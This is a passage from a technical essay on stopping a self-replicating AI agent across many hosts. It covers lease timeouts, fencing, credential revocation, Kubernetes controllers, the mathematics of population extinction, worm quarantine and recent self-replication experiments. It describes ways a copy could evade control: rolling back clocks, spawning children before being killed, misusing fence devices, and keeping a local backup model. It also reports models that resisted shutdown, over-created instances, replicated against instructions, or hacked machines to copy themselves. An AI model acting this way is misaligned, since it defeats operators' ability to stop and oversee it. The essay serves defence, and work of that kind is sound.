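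New chips also take years to design and longer to replace old ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips without such a mechanism will stay in use for a substantial period. An agent small enough to run on ordinary processors would not need a licensed chip.

### When the controlling host fails

The main objection to passive termination is that it kills healthy copies when the shadow's host fails, because no copy can renew. If hosts repeat their checks throughout the two-minute timeout, an outage of up to two minutes kills no copies, but a five-minute outage kills about 3,000 of the 10,000, and a 12-minute outage kills them all. Baumann and Rothermel acknowledge that the protocol doesn't cope well with lasting faults. An attacker could also bring down the shadow's host.

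The operator can keep the shadow on several hosts so that one failure doesn't matter, though Baumann and Rothermel leave this to future work. If any one host can grant a renewal, however, the operator has to delete the shadow on all of them, and a host the operator can't reach will keep granting renewals. Using three hosts and requiring two to approve each renewal is safer, because no copy can renew once the operator has deleted the shadow on any two.

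If each of the three hosts works 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, at least two are working 99.97 per cent of the time. This reduces the expected time without renewals from 88 hours a year with one host to under three hours, but the 10,000 copies and the three hosts send about 100 messages a second instead of 33. Healthy copies that can contact only one of the three hosts still stop.

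A longer grace period needs no extra hosts. With a timeout of an hour, outages of up to an hour kill no copies, but a copy that the operator wants to stop can run for 70 minutes instead of 12. The chip proposals allow much longer delays. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that there is time to restore communication or even deliver new licences by hand. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* would let chips store spare licences, and each spare adds its full term to the time the chip can run without approval. *Resourced Authority* (2026) goes furthest, with no need to contact the authority while a model is running. The chip checks a signed licence with a budget and an expiry date, so the authority can be offline until that date, but a licence already on the chip also stays valid until then.

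Baumann considered giving an agent some energy to use while its shadow is unreachable. The agent could keep working in case the connection returned in time, or sleep to make the energy last. This leaves the choice to a program that the operator may be trying to stop, though it is sensible for an agent searching for flights. The host could instead pause the copy when its time runs out and end it an hour later. A paused copy can do no damage, and a healthy one could resume with its memory intact once an allowance arrived. The operator loses up to an hour of work during an outage, and the host must make sure that only a valid allowance can lift the pause.

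Moving the shadow with the copies shortens the distance over which messages can fail. Baumann and Rothermel designed mobile shadows mainly to reduce communication when a group of agents moves far away. The shadow leaves pointers behind and must renew with its home host, so the operator can still end it from there. But if the connection to home breaks just after a renewal, the shadow can keep granting time for another ten minutes, and a copy that renews at the end of that period gets ten more. Baumann and Rothermel give the bound for this variant as twice the time to live, or 20 minutes, and the copy's own two-minute timeout brings it to 22. The shadow's new host can also crash, which kills all the copies that depend on the shadow.

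No choice of settings removes this trade-off, because a host that gets no reply can't distinguish withdrawn permission from a network failure. Any rule that keeps healthy copies running through an hour's outage also lets unwanted copies run for that hour. Long grace periods make sense for an agent that answers customers' questions, but if an agent can move money or break into other systems, the operator should set a short one and accept that some copies will be stopped unnecessarily.

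The keys for chip licences are a similar weak point. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed all the keys would permanently disable every chip that depended on them, while one who stole them could issue unlimited licences. Keeping backups in several places protects against destruction, but it also creates more places from which a key could be stolen. Requiring several parties to sign each licence protects against theft.

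### Who enforces the expiry

An expiry date on a copy works only if something outside the copy enforces it. The copy's host has to keep accurate time, ask for renewal and end the process if none comes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends time limits so that agents shut down automatically if orphaned, but a timer inside the agent's own code would be a poor way to do this, because the agent could delete it or a fault in the code could stop both the timer and the orderly shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) says more generally that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

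Baumann and Rothermel call their protocol robust against malicious agents. Apart from the gaps in the pseudo-code, that is fair as long as the host's software stays in control. If a copy gains administrator rights, it can set back the clock or replace the program that sends the checks. When no check arrives, the shadow's host will record the copy as ended after the time to live plus the timeout, even though the copy is still running.

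| What expires | What enforces it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Time to live | Software on the copy's host | Copies on hosts that ignore the rule or that the agent controls |
| Credential | The service that accepts it | The process itself, and its use of other credentials |
| Chip licence | The accelerator | Copies that use older chips, ordinary processors or a model hosted elsewhere |

Separate hardware can make enforcement harder to disable. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes Sentry, a watchdog that runs on a different processor from the agent. In one of Nvidia's designs, this processor sits between the agent and its model, and Sentry can isolate and stop an agent that tries to leave its permitted area. A lease timer there could cut off the agent's access to the model when the lease expired, even if the agent had taken over its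 host's operating system. This works only on supported hardware, and the description is based on Nvidia's announcement, not independent tests.

The host also has to apply the time limit to everything the agent starts. In the shadow protocol, a child inherits its parent's remaining time because the host's software creates the child. If a copy logs in to another host and launches a process there directly, that process has no shadow and no time limit. A cooperative host can prevent this by refusing to run any process that doesn't belong to a program with a valid lease. A stranger's machine has no such rule, so a copy there can keep running after the operator has deleted every shadow.

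## Stopping a copy by order or by cutting it off

In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe losing control of a program that copied itself between computers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and stopping it without finding a single copy. The centre had more than 100 small computers, called Altos, on one network, and many were idle at night. The program, called a worm, was made up of segments, each running on a different machine. To grow, a segment searched for an idle machine, sent it a request to restart from the network, and then sent it a copy of the program. The segments also sent each other status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and searched for another machine to replace it.

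One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted while moving between machines, so that every new segment crashed soon after it started. The surviving segments, still one short, then tried the next machine. Restarting a crashed machine by hand did not help, because it went back to its idle test program, which reported the machine as free when the worm queried it. The worm then took the machine over and crashed it again.

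The researchers could not walk round and switch off the surviving segments, because they could not tell which machines were running them and some machines were in locked rooms. They also could not force a machine to restart over the network. The Altos were deliberately designed to restart remotely only if the program running on them accepted the request, and a crashed machine had no program to accept it.

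However, Shoch and Hupp had prepared for an emergency. Every segment contained code that ended it when a particular packet arrived. They used a separate control program to send that packet over the network, and all worm activity stopped, leaving about 100 dead machines around the building.

The packet worked because it did not depend on knowing where the segments were, and because every running segment could still process it. This was partly luck, since the corruption had apparently damaged the code that ran when a segment started and could just as well have damaged the code that handled the packet. Shoch and Hupp later added a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shut down a worm that grew beyond a set size.

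### Orders, fencing and revocation

In active termination, the operator finds a copy and orders its host to end it. Shoch and Hupp mention an early program of this type, Reaper, which ran on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. It moved from machine to machine, looking for copies of another program, Creeper, and logging them out.

Fencing cuts a host off from power, network or storage, and works even if the host doesn't carry out orders. Revocation cancels the agent's credentials, so outside services reject its requests, but the process keeps running. The operator can order a stop only if the host still responds, and can fence the host only if a power controller or network switch does. Revocation requires a response only from the service that accepts the credentials.

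In Baumann's pseudo-code, a search returns only the address of the copy's host, so the copy may leave that host before a separate stop order arrives. Including the stop order in the search request is safer.

### How a stopped agent comes back

**A copy can start a child process just before it is killed.** Suppose a host lists the agent's processes and finds only process 400. If process 400 starts process 401 before the host kills 400, process 401 will keep running. The host can prevent this by first pausing the whole container, so that nothing in it can start a new process, and then killing every process in it. Recent versions of Linux can also kill a container's processes as a unit, including any that start during the operation.

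A child on another host is harder to catch, because the request to start it may already be in a queue. If the scheduler checks for a ban only when it receives a request, it may accept the request before the ban and start the child afterward. Hosts should therefore check for a ban when they start a program.

**The cluster replaces copies that the operator kills.** In Kubernetes, a controller called a ReplicaSet keeps the number of pods at a target. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* explains that the controller also replaces a pod if someone changes its labels to take it out of service for examination, so an investigator who sets a copy aside this way causes Kubernetes to start another.

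The remedy is to remove the controlling job before its instances. Deleting a ReplicaSet deletes its pods by default. But a ReplicaSet usually belongs to a Deployment, which will replace it, so the operator has to delete the Deployment. Lowering the target number of pods is less reliable. If the operator lowers it to one, an autoscaler (a program that adjusts the target to demand) with a minimum of three will raise it again. The ReplicaSet's own rules also determine which pods end, so the copy that the operator wanted to stop may keep running.

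Kubernetes has an "orphan" option that deletes the controller and leaves its pods running. This is useful if investigators want to examine the copies, because without the controller Kubernetes won't replace a copy that stops. But if someone later creates a ReplicaSet that selects pods by the same labels, it will adopt the old copies. Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* describes another option, foreground deletion, which keeps the controller's record until Kubernetes has deleted the records of its pods. If one pod is on a host that has stopped responding, the controller's record stays in the list too, so the operator can see that the job is unfinished.

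**A host that was offline returns with an old copy.** Xerox's researchers met this problem in databases copied across many sites. *Deletion and Death Certificates*, a draft of part of a longer paper, explains that if one site only deletes an item, the other sites' routine updates will copy it back. The remedy is to replace the item with a dated record of its deletion, called a death certificate, which spreads like any other data. A site that has both the death certificate and an old copy of the item deletes the old copy.

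Keeping every death certificate forever would take up space, but discarding them lets old data reappear. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1989) proposes that most sites discard a certificate after a while and a few keep it in dormant form. If an old copy of the data reaches a site that holds a dormant certificate, the certificate becomes active and spreads again. Each certificate has two dates, the first determining which copies it cancels and the second how long it stays active. Reactivation changes only the second.

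The two dates also matter when banning an agent. Suppose the operator bans an agent at 2:30 and approves a repaired version at 6:00. A month later, a host returns with a copy from 1:00. The reactivated ban is still dated 2:30, so it removes the old copy but not the repaired version. If reactivation had given the ban a new date, it would have removed the repaired version too.

Bans are small enough for every host to keep them all permanently, but a host must apply them sooner than a database must apply deletions. An old database entry usually does little harm before the next update removes it, whereas an agent can act as soon as it starts. A host that comes back online must therefore read the current bans before it starts any other program, and it should not start any others if it cannot get the bans.

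### The order of steps for the 12 copies

These remedies work only in the right order. For the running example, the operator should proceed as follows:

1. Write a dated ban that lists the agent's images, keys and memory files, and store it where every host reads it before starting a program. At the same time, revoke the agent's credentials and block its account with the model company, since neither requires a search.
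2. Get confirmation from all three schedulers and the 960 hosts that answer that they now refuse any start the ban covers, including requests already in a queue.
3. Delete the agent's autoscalers and scheduled jobs, and then its Deployments.
4. Order each host to end any remaining processes of the agent, one whole container at a time, and to report only once the processes have gone.
5. Fence every host that has not confirmed both the ban and the stop. In the example, these are the 15 silent hosts that belong to the operator.
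6. Let a fenced host back in only after it has read the ban and the operator has checked it for copies.

Banning one agent lets other work continue, unlike freezing all starts and moves. But an agent that has changed its name and rebuilt its image can evade the ban, so a general freeze is safer while the operator searches the hosts. Baumann required termination protocols to work without freezing the system, which made sense for a network with many owners, where nobody had the authority to freeze every machine. An operator who controls all 1,000 hosts has that authority, and a 15-minute freeze is reasonable if the agent is dangerous.

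Restarting Shoch and Hupp's Altos by hand failed because the machines rejoined the network while the worm was still running and nothing yet prevented it from taking them over again.

### Fencing the silent hosts

Red Hat's *Fencing*, part of the manual for the cluster software Pacemaker, defines fencing as making a host unable to run the cluster's programs, even when the host does not respond to commands. Pacemaker also fences a responsive host if a program on it fails to stop. Fencing methods differ in what the operator cuts off.

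| What the operator cuts | How | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A remotely controlled power switch, or a management controller in the host | Nothing until the power returns, when a copy can start from the disk |
| Network | A network switch disables the host's connection | The copy, its work on the local disk, and its use of any other connection |
| Shared storage | The storage device refuses the host's requests | The copy and its use of the internet |

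Red Hat's manual is mainly about protecting data, and cutting off storage is often enough for that. To keep an agent from sending payments or breaking into other systems, the operator should cut power or the network. Cutting the network preserves the host's memory for investigators. Cutting power erases it, but is the only one of the three methods that stops the copy.

A fence device is useful only if it still works when the host doesn't. Red Hat advises that fence devices should not rely on the cluster's own network, that at least one device for each host should have a separate power supply, and that no device should depend on a working host. The last condition rules out a script that logs in to the host to shut it down. If the 15 silent hosts are behind a broken switch, their power controllers must be connected through a different switch, or a technician will have to unplug the hosts at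 the rack.

The operator should also confirm that the power is off. Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* reproduces a warning that one widely available fencing program may report success before the host has lost power. Fence devices can often reboot a host as well as shut it down, and the operator should choose shutdown when stopping an agent.

Some hosts can fence themselves. SUSE, a Linux company, describes a method that uses only a watchdog, a timer that restarts the host unless software keeps resetting it. Like a lease, this works even during a network partition. But restarting doesn't delete the agent's files, so the host still has to check the ban when it comes back up.

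An agent could also misuse fencing. By default, any host in a Pacemaker cluster can use any fence device, according to Red Hat. A copy with administrator rights on one host might therefore switch off others, including the one the operator is working from. Pacemaker normally allows only the part of a partitioned cluster that has a quorum, usually a majority of hosts, to fence the rest. This rule does not apply to fencing that an administrator starts, so it offers little protection against an agent with administrator rights. The operator should keep the fence devices' passwords off any host that runs agents.

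After the operator cuts a host off from the network or storage, some devices need a separate command to restore access. A convenient time to check the host for copies is before giving that command. It is also better to bring hosts back a few at a time. Shoch and Hupp found that 120 machines restarting together could overload the server that supplied their software, so they gave each machine a random delay.

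### Numbered tokens

A storage service can also protect itself from an outdated copy without cutting off the host. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a method based on fencing tokens, which are numbers that increase each time a program gets permission to write:

1. Program A gets permission to write to a file, with a time limit and the number 33.
2. Program A pauses for longer than the time limit.
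3. Program B gets permission with the number 34 and writes to the file.
4. Program A resumes, unaware that its permission has expired, and sends its own write with the number 33.
5. The storage service has already accepted a write numbered 34, so it refuses the one numbered 33.

Program A can't avoid the problem by checking the time just before it writes, because the pause may come between the check and the write. The network may also delay the request. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late. The numbers must keep increasing, because a random number would not show which permission was newer.

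The example works because program B replaces program A. When an operator stops an agent for good, no new copy sends a higher number, so a surviving copy with the latest number can still write. The operator has to get a new number and use it to make a harmless write to every storage service the agent can reach, or raise the lowest number that each service accepts.

Tokens protect only services that check them. The operator can add the check to the cluster's own storage, but usually not to a bank or an email provider. The copy keeps running, and it can still read a service's data and send it elsewhere unless the service also checks tokens on reads.

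### Revoking credentials

How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how a service checks the credential. For an ordinary access key, the service checks a list on each request. If the operator deletes the key, the next request fails, unless the service has cached the result of an earlier lookup.

To create a signed token, the issuer writes down who the holder is, what the holder may do and when the permission ends, then signs this text with a private key. A service can check the signature with the issuer's public key without contacting the issuer, so the check is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But if the operator cancels the token, its signature and expiry time stay the same, so a service that checks only these will accept it until it expires.

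Suppose each of the 12 copies has a signed token that lasts an hour, and the copies renewed their tokens at random times. If the operator stops all renewals at 2:30, the last of the 12 tokens will expire at about 3:25 on average, and possibly as late as 3:30.

The services could instead check every token against a list of cancelled ones, but this loses some of the speed and independence that signed tokens were meant to provide. In an emergency, the issuer can replace its signing key. Once services stop trusting the old key, they reject every token signed with it, including those of healthy programs. The operator must also cancel the long-lived credential that the agent uses to obtain tokens, or a copy can request a new token.

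If several programs share a key, revoking it cuts them all off, which may tempt the operator to delay. Giving each agent its own keys avoids this problem. Revocation is especially useful for the 15 silent hosts, because a copy on one of them may still be connected to the internet. But revocation doesn't show that the copy has stopped, and it doesn't prevent work that needs no credential, such as deleting files on the host.

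### Withdrawing a hosted model

If the agent calls a hosted model, the operator can cut all 12 copies off from it at once. Deleting the agent's key takes seconds and affects only programs that use that key. Blocking the whole account also stops copies that use keys the operator has forgotten. The model company could withdraw the model from everybody, which would stop copies that use keys stolen from other customers. But that would interrupt every other customer's work, so a company is unlikely to do it for one agent.

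The operator still has to stop the processes on the hosts, because a script that makes, say, 200 payments may finish without calling the model again. The model company's log of refused requests may help locate copies that keep retrying.

No single action stops every copy that carries its own weights, so the operator must find and stop each one or fence its host. Removing the model from a public download site doesn't affect copies that already have it. A sensible search for a large model starts with the hosts with enough accelerators to run it.

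An agent that normally uses a hosted model could also keep a small local one as a backup, so the operator should check for this before relying on cutting off access to the hosted model.

### If a copy resists

In tests, some AI models have acted to avoid or delay their own shutdown. It is uncertain how often an agent would do this in ordinary use, but the operator can choose a method that does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

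A stop message to the agent has to pass through its model. The model may misread it or finish the current task first, and if the surrounding code has hung, the model never receives it. The worm's stop packet had a similar weakness, because each segment's own code had to act on it. An order to the host avoids this, because the operating system ends the process without involving the model.

A program stopped without warning may leave a half-written file or an unfinished transfer, so Kubernetes normally signals a container's main process to end, then kills whatever is left after 30 seconds. This is sensible for most programs, but 30 seconds is long enough for an agent to send a payment or start a child elsewhere.

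If the agent is doing damage, the operator should reduce the 30-second wait to one second, but not to zero, which Kubernetes treats as a forced deletion. If an orderly finish matters more, the host can block the container's network access and prevent it from starting new processes during the wait. The copy can then close its files but can't contact anything outside the host.

If the agent has taken over the host, the operator should cut the power instead, using a device that the agent has no password for.

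## Copies that start new copies faster than they are removed

An operator who stops copies one at a time may never finish if the remaining copies keep starting new ones. Whether this happens depends mainly on two rates. The replication rate is the average number of working copies that each running copy starts per hour. The removal rate is the average number of copies the operator stops per hour for each copy running. At a removal rate of 1.0, a copy runs for an hour on average before the operator stops it.

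According to Qu and colleagues, an agent that copies itself must replicate faster than others take its copies down in order to persist. This condition is about right for a large population, but a small one may die out even when it meets the condition, because chance matters more when there are few copies.

### When a population of copies dies out

In the simplest model, copies act independently and at random moments. Each copy starts b new copies per hour on average, and the operator removes each copy at a rate of d per hour. If there are n copies now, the expected number after t hours is n × e^((b − d)t).

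To find the chance that the whole population eventually dies out, let q be the chance that one copy and all its descendants disappear.

1. The next thing that happens to the copy is either a removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the start of a new copy, with probability b/(b + d).
2. A removal ends the line. After a start there are two copies, and both of their lines have to end, which has a chance of q × q.
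3. Therefore q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d), which rearranges to (q − 1)(bq − d) = 0.
4. The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, and the smaller one is correct. The chance that the line has ended within a given number of steps starts at zero and rises, but it can't pass the smaller solution.
5. For n copies, all n lines have to end, so the chance is q to the power of n.

If removal is at least as fast as replication, the population is certain to die out. If removal is slower, the population dies out with probability (d/b)^n, where d is the rate at which each copy is removed, b is the rate at which each copy starts new ones, and n is the initial number of copies.

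Suppose the 12 copies each start new ones at an average rate of 1.2 an hour, and the operator removes copies at an average rate of 1.0 per copy per hour. The chance that they all die out is (1.0/1.2)^12, or about 11 per cent. Otherwise the population keeps growing. The expected number of copies doubles about every three and a half hours. If there were only one copy to start with, the chance of dying out would be 83 per cent, so it helps to act while there are few copies.

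If each copy starts only 0.8 new ones an hour, the copies are certain to die out eventually. The expected number falls below one after about 12 hours, but at that point there is still a 19 per cent chance that at least one is running. The operator has to continue for 27 hours to be 99 per cent sure that none is left. The table gives the same figures for other replication rates, with the removal rate fixed at 1.0.

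| New copies per copy per hour | Chance that 12 copies die out | Time until the chance that none is left reaches 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 7 hours |
| 0.5 | Certain | 13 hours |
| 0.8 | Certain | 27 hours |
| 1.0 | Certain | 50 days |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent | Never |
| 2.0 | 1 in 4,096 | Never |

When copies start new copies as fast as they are removed, they are certain to die out in theory, but this takes too long to be of much use to an operator. A freeze that every host enforces would reduce the replication rate to zero.

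### Where the model is too simple

The model treats removals as independent, but a method that works on one host usually works on many, and one that fails may fail everywhere. For example, the operator's search might be equally likely to recognise the agent, giving a removal rate of 2.0 per copy an hour, or to miss every copy, giving a rate of zero. If each copy starts 0.8 new copies an hour, the model uses the average removal rate of 1.0 and predicts certain extinction, even though there is a 50% chance that no copies are removed and the population keeps growing.

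An average removal rate can also hide a copy that nobody is removing. If the operator removes 11 copies at a rate of 1.1 each and can't reach the twelfth, the average across all twelve is still about 1.0. The twelfth copy, perhaps on one of the 15 silent hosts, keeps starting new copies until the operator fences its host.

The removal rate is zero until somebody notices the problem. If nobody removes anything for the first three hours, 12 copies that each start 0.8 new ones an hour become about 130. If removal then begins at a rate of 1.0 per copy per hour, the expected number takes about another 24 hours to fall below one.

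If people remove the copies, the removal rate per copy falls as the copies multiply. Suppose a team can remove 12 copies an hour, however many are running. With 12 copies running, the removal rate is 1.0 per copy per hour. If each copy starts an average of 0.8 new copies an hour, 15 copies start 12 an hour, as many as the team can remove, and a larger population grows on average. The original 12 may grow past 15 by chance before they die out. With these figures, the population has an 18 per cent chance of never dying out, even if the team works at full speed down to the last copy.

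The model also allows a new copy to start another immediately. If every copy instead needs at least an hour to start another, an operator who removes each copy within an hour prevents any growth.

The number of hosts also limits growth. If copies choose among the 1,000 hosts at random, and a start fails when the chosen host already has a copy, growth slows as the hosts fill up. With 1.2 starts and 1.0 removals, the population levels off at about a sixth of the hosts, or 167 copies. It could still die out by chance, but that would take on the order of a thousand years on average.

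A partial ban can reduce the number of copies if enough hosts refuse the agent. If each copy would start new copies at rate b without a ban and is removed at rate d, the share of hosts that refuse must exceed 1 − d/b to bring the replication rate below 1.0. That threshold is one sixth for an agent that starts 1.2 copies for every removal, and 90 per cent for one that starts ten. This assumes that copies choose hosts without knowing which will refuse, and lose time on those that do.

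### How quickly a defence has to react

Internet worms have posed the same problem at much higher speeds. In July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. In 2003, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used computer simulations in *Internet Quarantine* to work out how quickly a defence would have to react to contain such a worm.

They simulated 360,000 vulnerable hosts scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected host tried ten random addresses a second, and infected any vulnerable host it found there at once. They compared two defences, both of which began after a set reaction time:

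- With blacklisting, every other host ignored traffic from an infected host once the reaction time had passed since that host's infection.
- With content filtering, hosts recognised the worm itself and ignored all its traffic once the reaction time had passed since the first infection.

A defence succeeded if no more than 1 per cent of the vulnerable hosts had become infected after 24 hours. To achieve this, blacklisting had to react in less than 20 minutes, while content filtering could take up to two hours. The limit for blacklisting is 20 minutes because an infected host, trying ten random addresses a second, finds a vulnerable one about that often. A host that the defence cuts off sooner infects fewer than one other on average, which means that removal is faster than replication.

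Content filtering allows more time than blacklisting because one update blocks every copy. Sending a stop order to each copy is like blacklisting, since each new copy requires another order. A ban on the agent's image resembles content filtering.

Limiting a worm that tries 100 addresses a second to a tenth of the hosts requires a reaction time of at most 3 minutes for blacklisting or 18 minutes for filtering. (A later passage gives the same 18 minutes for a limit of 1 per cent, which is probably a slip.) At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering has to begin within two minutes.

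Chance events early in an outbreak greatly affect how fast a worm spreads, so Moore and colleagues ran each simulation at least 100 times and planned for a worm that spread faster than in 95 per cent of the runs. Without any defence, the worm infected an average of 55 per cent of the vulnerable hosts after four hours, but 80 per cent in the faster runs.

These figures apply only if every host takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues then simulated an outbreak with the vulnerable hosts in the networks where Code-Red had infected them, and let only some networks filter traffic. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edge of three-quarters of customer networks still allowed the worm to infect over a quarter of the vulnerable hosts in a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept the share infected below 5 per cent, because most traffic passes through a few large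 providers.

Filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infection below 18 per cent against the worm that tries 100 addresses a second, even if they reacted in under a second. These providers cover about 99 per cent of the paths between vulnerable hosts. An infected host can still find a new victim about every three hours through the remaining 1 per cent. Nothing in the simulation cleans infected hosts, so at that rate their number grows more than 1,000-fold in a day.

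The operator of three clusters has some advantages over the defenders in these simulations. It can end the copies as well as block their traffic, and an agent that carries large model weights can't copy itself in a fraction of a second. But a 50-kilobyte agent that calls a hosted model could spread nearly as fast as a worm. Removal can also be slow when thousands of organisations have to do it. It took 16 days for most of the hosts infected by Code-Red to be patched, and thousands were still unpatched six weeks later.

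### What AI agents have done in experiments

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into four kinds of skill: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting the model up on new machines, and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, according to the summary of the results in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

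This measure is generous, because a model with only a 7 per cent chance of success on each try has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the tries are independent. The institute also scored each skill separately, so a model could do well without completing a replication. In a later report, from December 2025, the institute found that success on its replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. It saw no model try to replicate unprompted.

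**Agents with permission to start instances.** In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how many copies agents start when nobody mentions copying. They ran 21 model variants as services on a Kubernetes cluster and let them run commands on it. Each variant had ten trials in each of two settings. In the first, each had to keep its service responsive as requests increased. Claude Sonnet 4 created 20 instances across its ten trials and never more than the task required. Qwen-2.5-72B created 66 and exceeded the requirement in every trial.

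In the second setting, an automatic process kept reducing the number of instances, and the agent's task was to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 now created too many instances in nine of its ten trials. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of this experiment. Of the 21 variants, 11 created too many instances in at least three of their ten trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash created 90 instances in total.

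These agents only had to ask the scheduler for more instances, which is the normal way to keep a service running and much easier than copying a model to a new machine. The results therefore don't show that the agents were trying to preserve themselves. When the model o4-mini was told not to use cluster resources, it replicated in two of ten trials. When the instructions also threatened it with shutdown, it replicated in three of ten. That difference is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that a threat of shutdown can override a restriction.

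In the second setting, removing copies led some agents to start more. The replication rate in the model then depends on the removal rate, so the operator should revoke the agent's permission to start instances before deleting any.

**Replication across four virtual machines.** Air and colleagues gave agents a harder task. Each had to break into another machine, copy a model and its surrounding code there, and get the new copy to answer requests. The researchers built the target machines. Each had one simple security flaw, no further defences, and a password that gave access to the whole machine, stored where an intruder could find it. The agent's instructions also named the target.

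Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not copy their own weights, which stay on the companies' servers, so they copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B. The open-weight models copied themselves. The table gives the results for the first target.

| Model | Runs in which the model refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 |
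| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. Some models often refused, but the researchers found their refusals inconsistent.

The researchers also tested whether a new copy could make another. They saved the machine that a Qwen3.5-122B agent had set up, used it to attack a second target, and repeated this for a third. Among runs without a refusal, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first target, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. If these chances are independent, a chain of three would succeed about once in 900 attempts. The targets had different flaws, so the decline may not mean that later copies worked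 less well.

The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain on four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started the first copy with a single instruction and did not intervene until the third new copy was running. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per new copy. Air and colleagues describe one such run and give no success rate, so their result doesn't show how often a chain of three would succeed.

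In the four-machine run, each copy had one target to attack. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent spreads when its copies can choose among many. They released one agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines with different operating systems and let it run for seven days without human help. They repeated this 15 times.

The agent used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that most AI models run on. Only five of the 33 hosts counted as having one. Copies on the other hosts sent their requests to a model on another machine.

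On average, the agent gained administrator access to 23.1 hosts and started a working copy on 20.4 of them. The longest chains of copies had seven generations. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to take over a host succeeded, but when one copy failed, others could try the same host later. Once it controlled a host, it started a copy there 88 per cent of the time. Because the agent sometimes changed its own code, the researchers checked each host directly instead of relying on its logs alone.

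Every host had at least one planted flaw, and none ran software to detect or block attacks. To save hardware, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of processors, so the agent did not have to set it up on each new host. They acknowledge that this may have made the spread look faster. In a separate test, the agent set up the model itself in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

### From success rates to a rate of spread

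Whether copies multiply depends on how often attempts succeed, how long each attempt takes, how many targets are available, and how quickly somebody removes the copies. In the two break-in studies, nobody tried to remove copies while they spread, so there is no removal rate to compare with the replication rate.

Figures from the four-machine run give a rough estimate of how quickly copies must be removed. If an attempt takes 54 minutes and succeeds a third of the time, as it did for Qwen3.6-27B on the first target, each copy starts about 0.37 new ones an hour. To keep the number of copies from growing, an operator would have to remove them within two hours and 40 minutes on average. That is feasible on well-monitored clusters, but Air and colleagues cite a security company's figure of ten days for the median time to detect an intrusion. In ten days, a copy could make about 270 attempts, and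 on average only one would need to succeed to replace it.

This makes the supply of targets more important than the success rate. A copy can't make 270 attempts unless it can find that many machines. Each machine has to be reachable and poorly protected, with a suitable graphics processor and enough disk space for the weights (119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model). Air and colleagues expect finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

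The 33-host experiment also suggests slower growth than the simple model predicts. Constant rates would give exponential growth, but the number of copies at first rose roughly in a straight line, then more slowly as the easier hosts ran out. Over the whole week, the copies together reached one new host every eight hours on average, so the rate per copy fell as the population grew. This result is an unreliable guide to growth on a larger network, which might have more easy hosts, or on a real company's network, where most machines would have fewer flaws and some protection.

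An agent could also rent machines instead of breaking into them, as Qu and colleagues describe. Its replication rate would then depend on its profit, because it would have to pay for its current servers as well as any new ones. They mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, or about $1.20 an hour before expenses. According to Air and colleagues, renting a server with one suitable processor costs $1 to $2 an hour. That income would barely keep one copy running, with little or nothing left to start a second.

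Lower prices or more capable agents could change this. But if the copies all pay for servers from one account that the operator controls, the operator can stop them from renting more by emptying it, even without knowing where they are.

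## Copies on machines that belong to others

A copy may rent a server from a company the operator has never dealt with, or break into a stranger's machine. The operator then has no right to search that machine, no software on it to enforce a lease, and no switch to cut its power. To find and stop the copy, the operator needs help from someone with authority over the machine, whether its owner, the company that hosts it, or a court.

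Suppose the model company's log shows requests with the agent's key from an address outside the operator's 1,000 hosts. The operator can look up which company the address belongs to and send that company a report. The report has to include the exact time of each request, because providers reassign addresses. The agent's files might contain a password for the machine, but in many countries the operator would be committing a crime by using it without the owner's permission.

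| Who | What they can do | What may get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's owner | End the process and wipe the disk | The owner may ignore the report or want the copy to run |
| Hosting company | Pause or delete a rented machine, or cut off its network | The machine may also run an innocent customer's business |
| Internet provider | Notify the customer or block the connection | The process keeps running |
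| Court | Order companies to act, or let police take over servers | Its orders may have no force abroad |

The nearest precedents are botnets, networks of machines that somebody has infected with malicious software and controls remotely. Police and companies have tried to shut down many of them, with mixed results.

### Conficker

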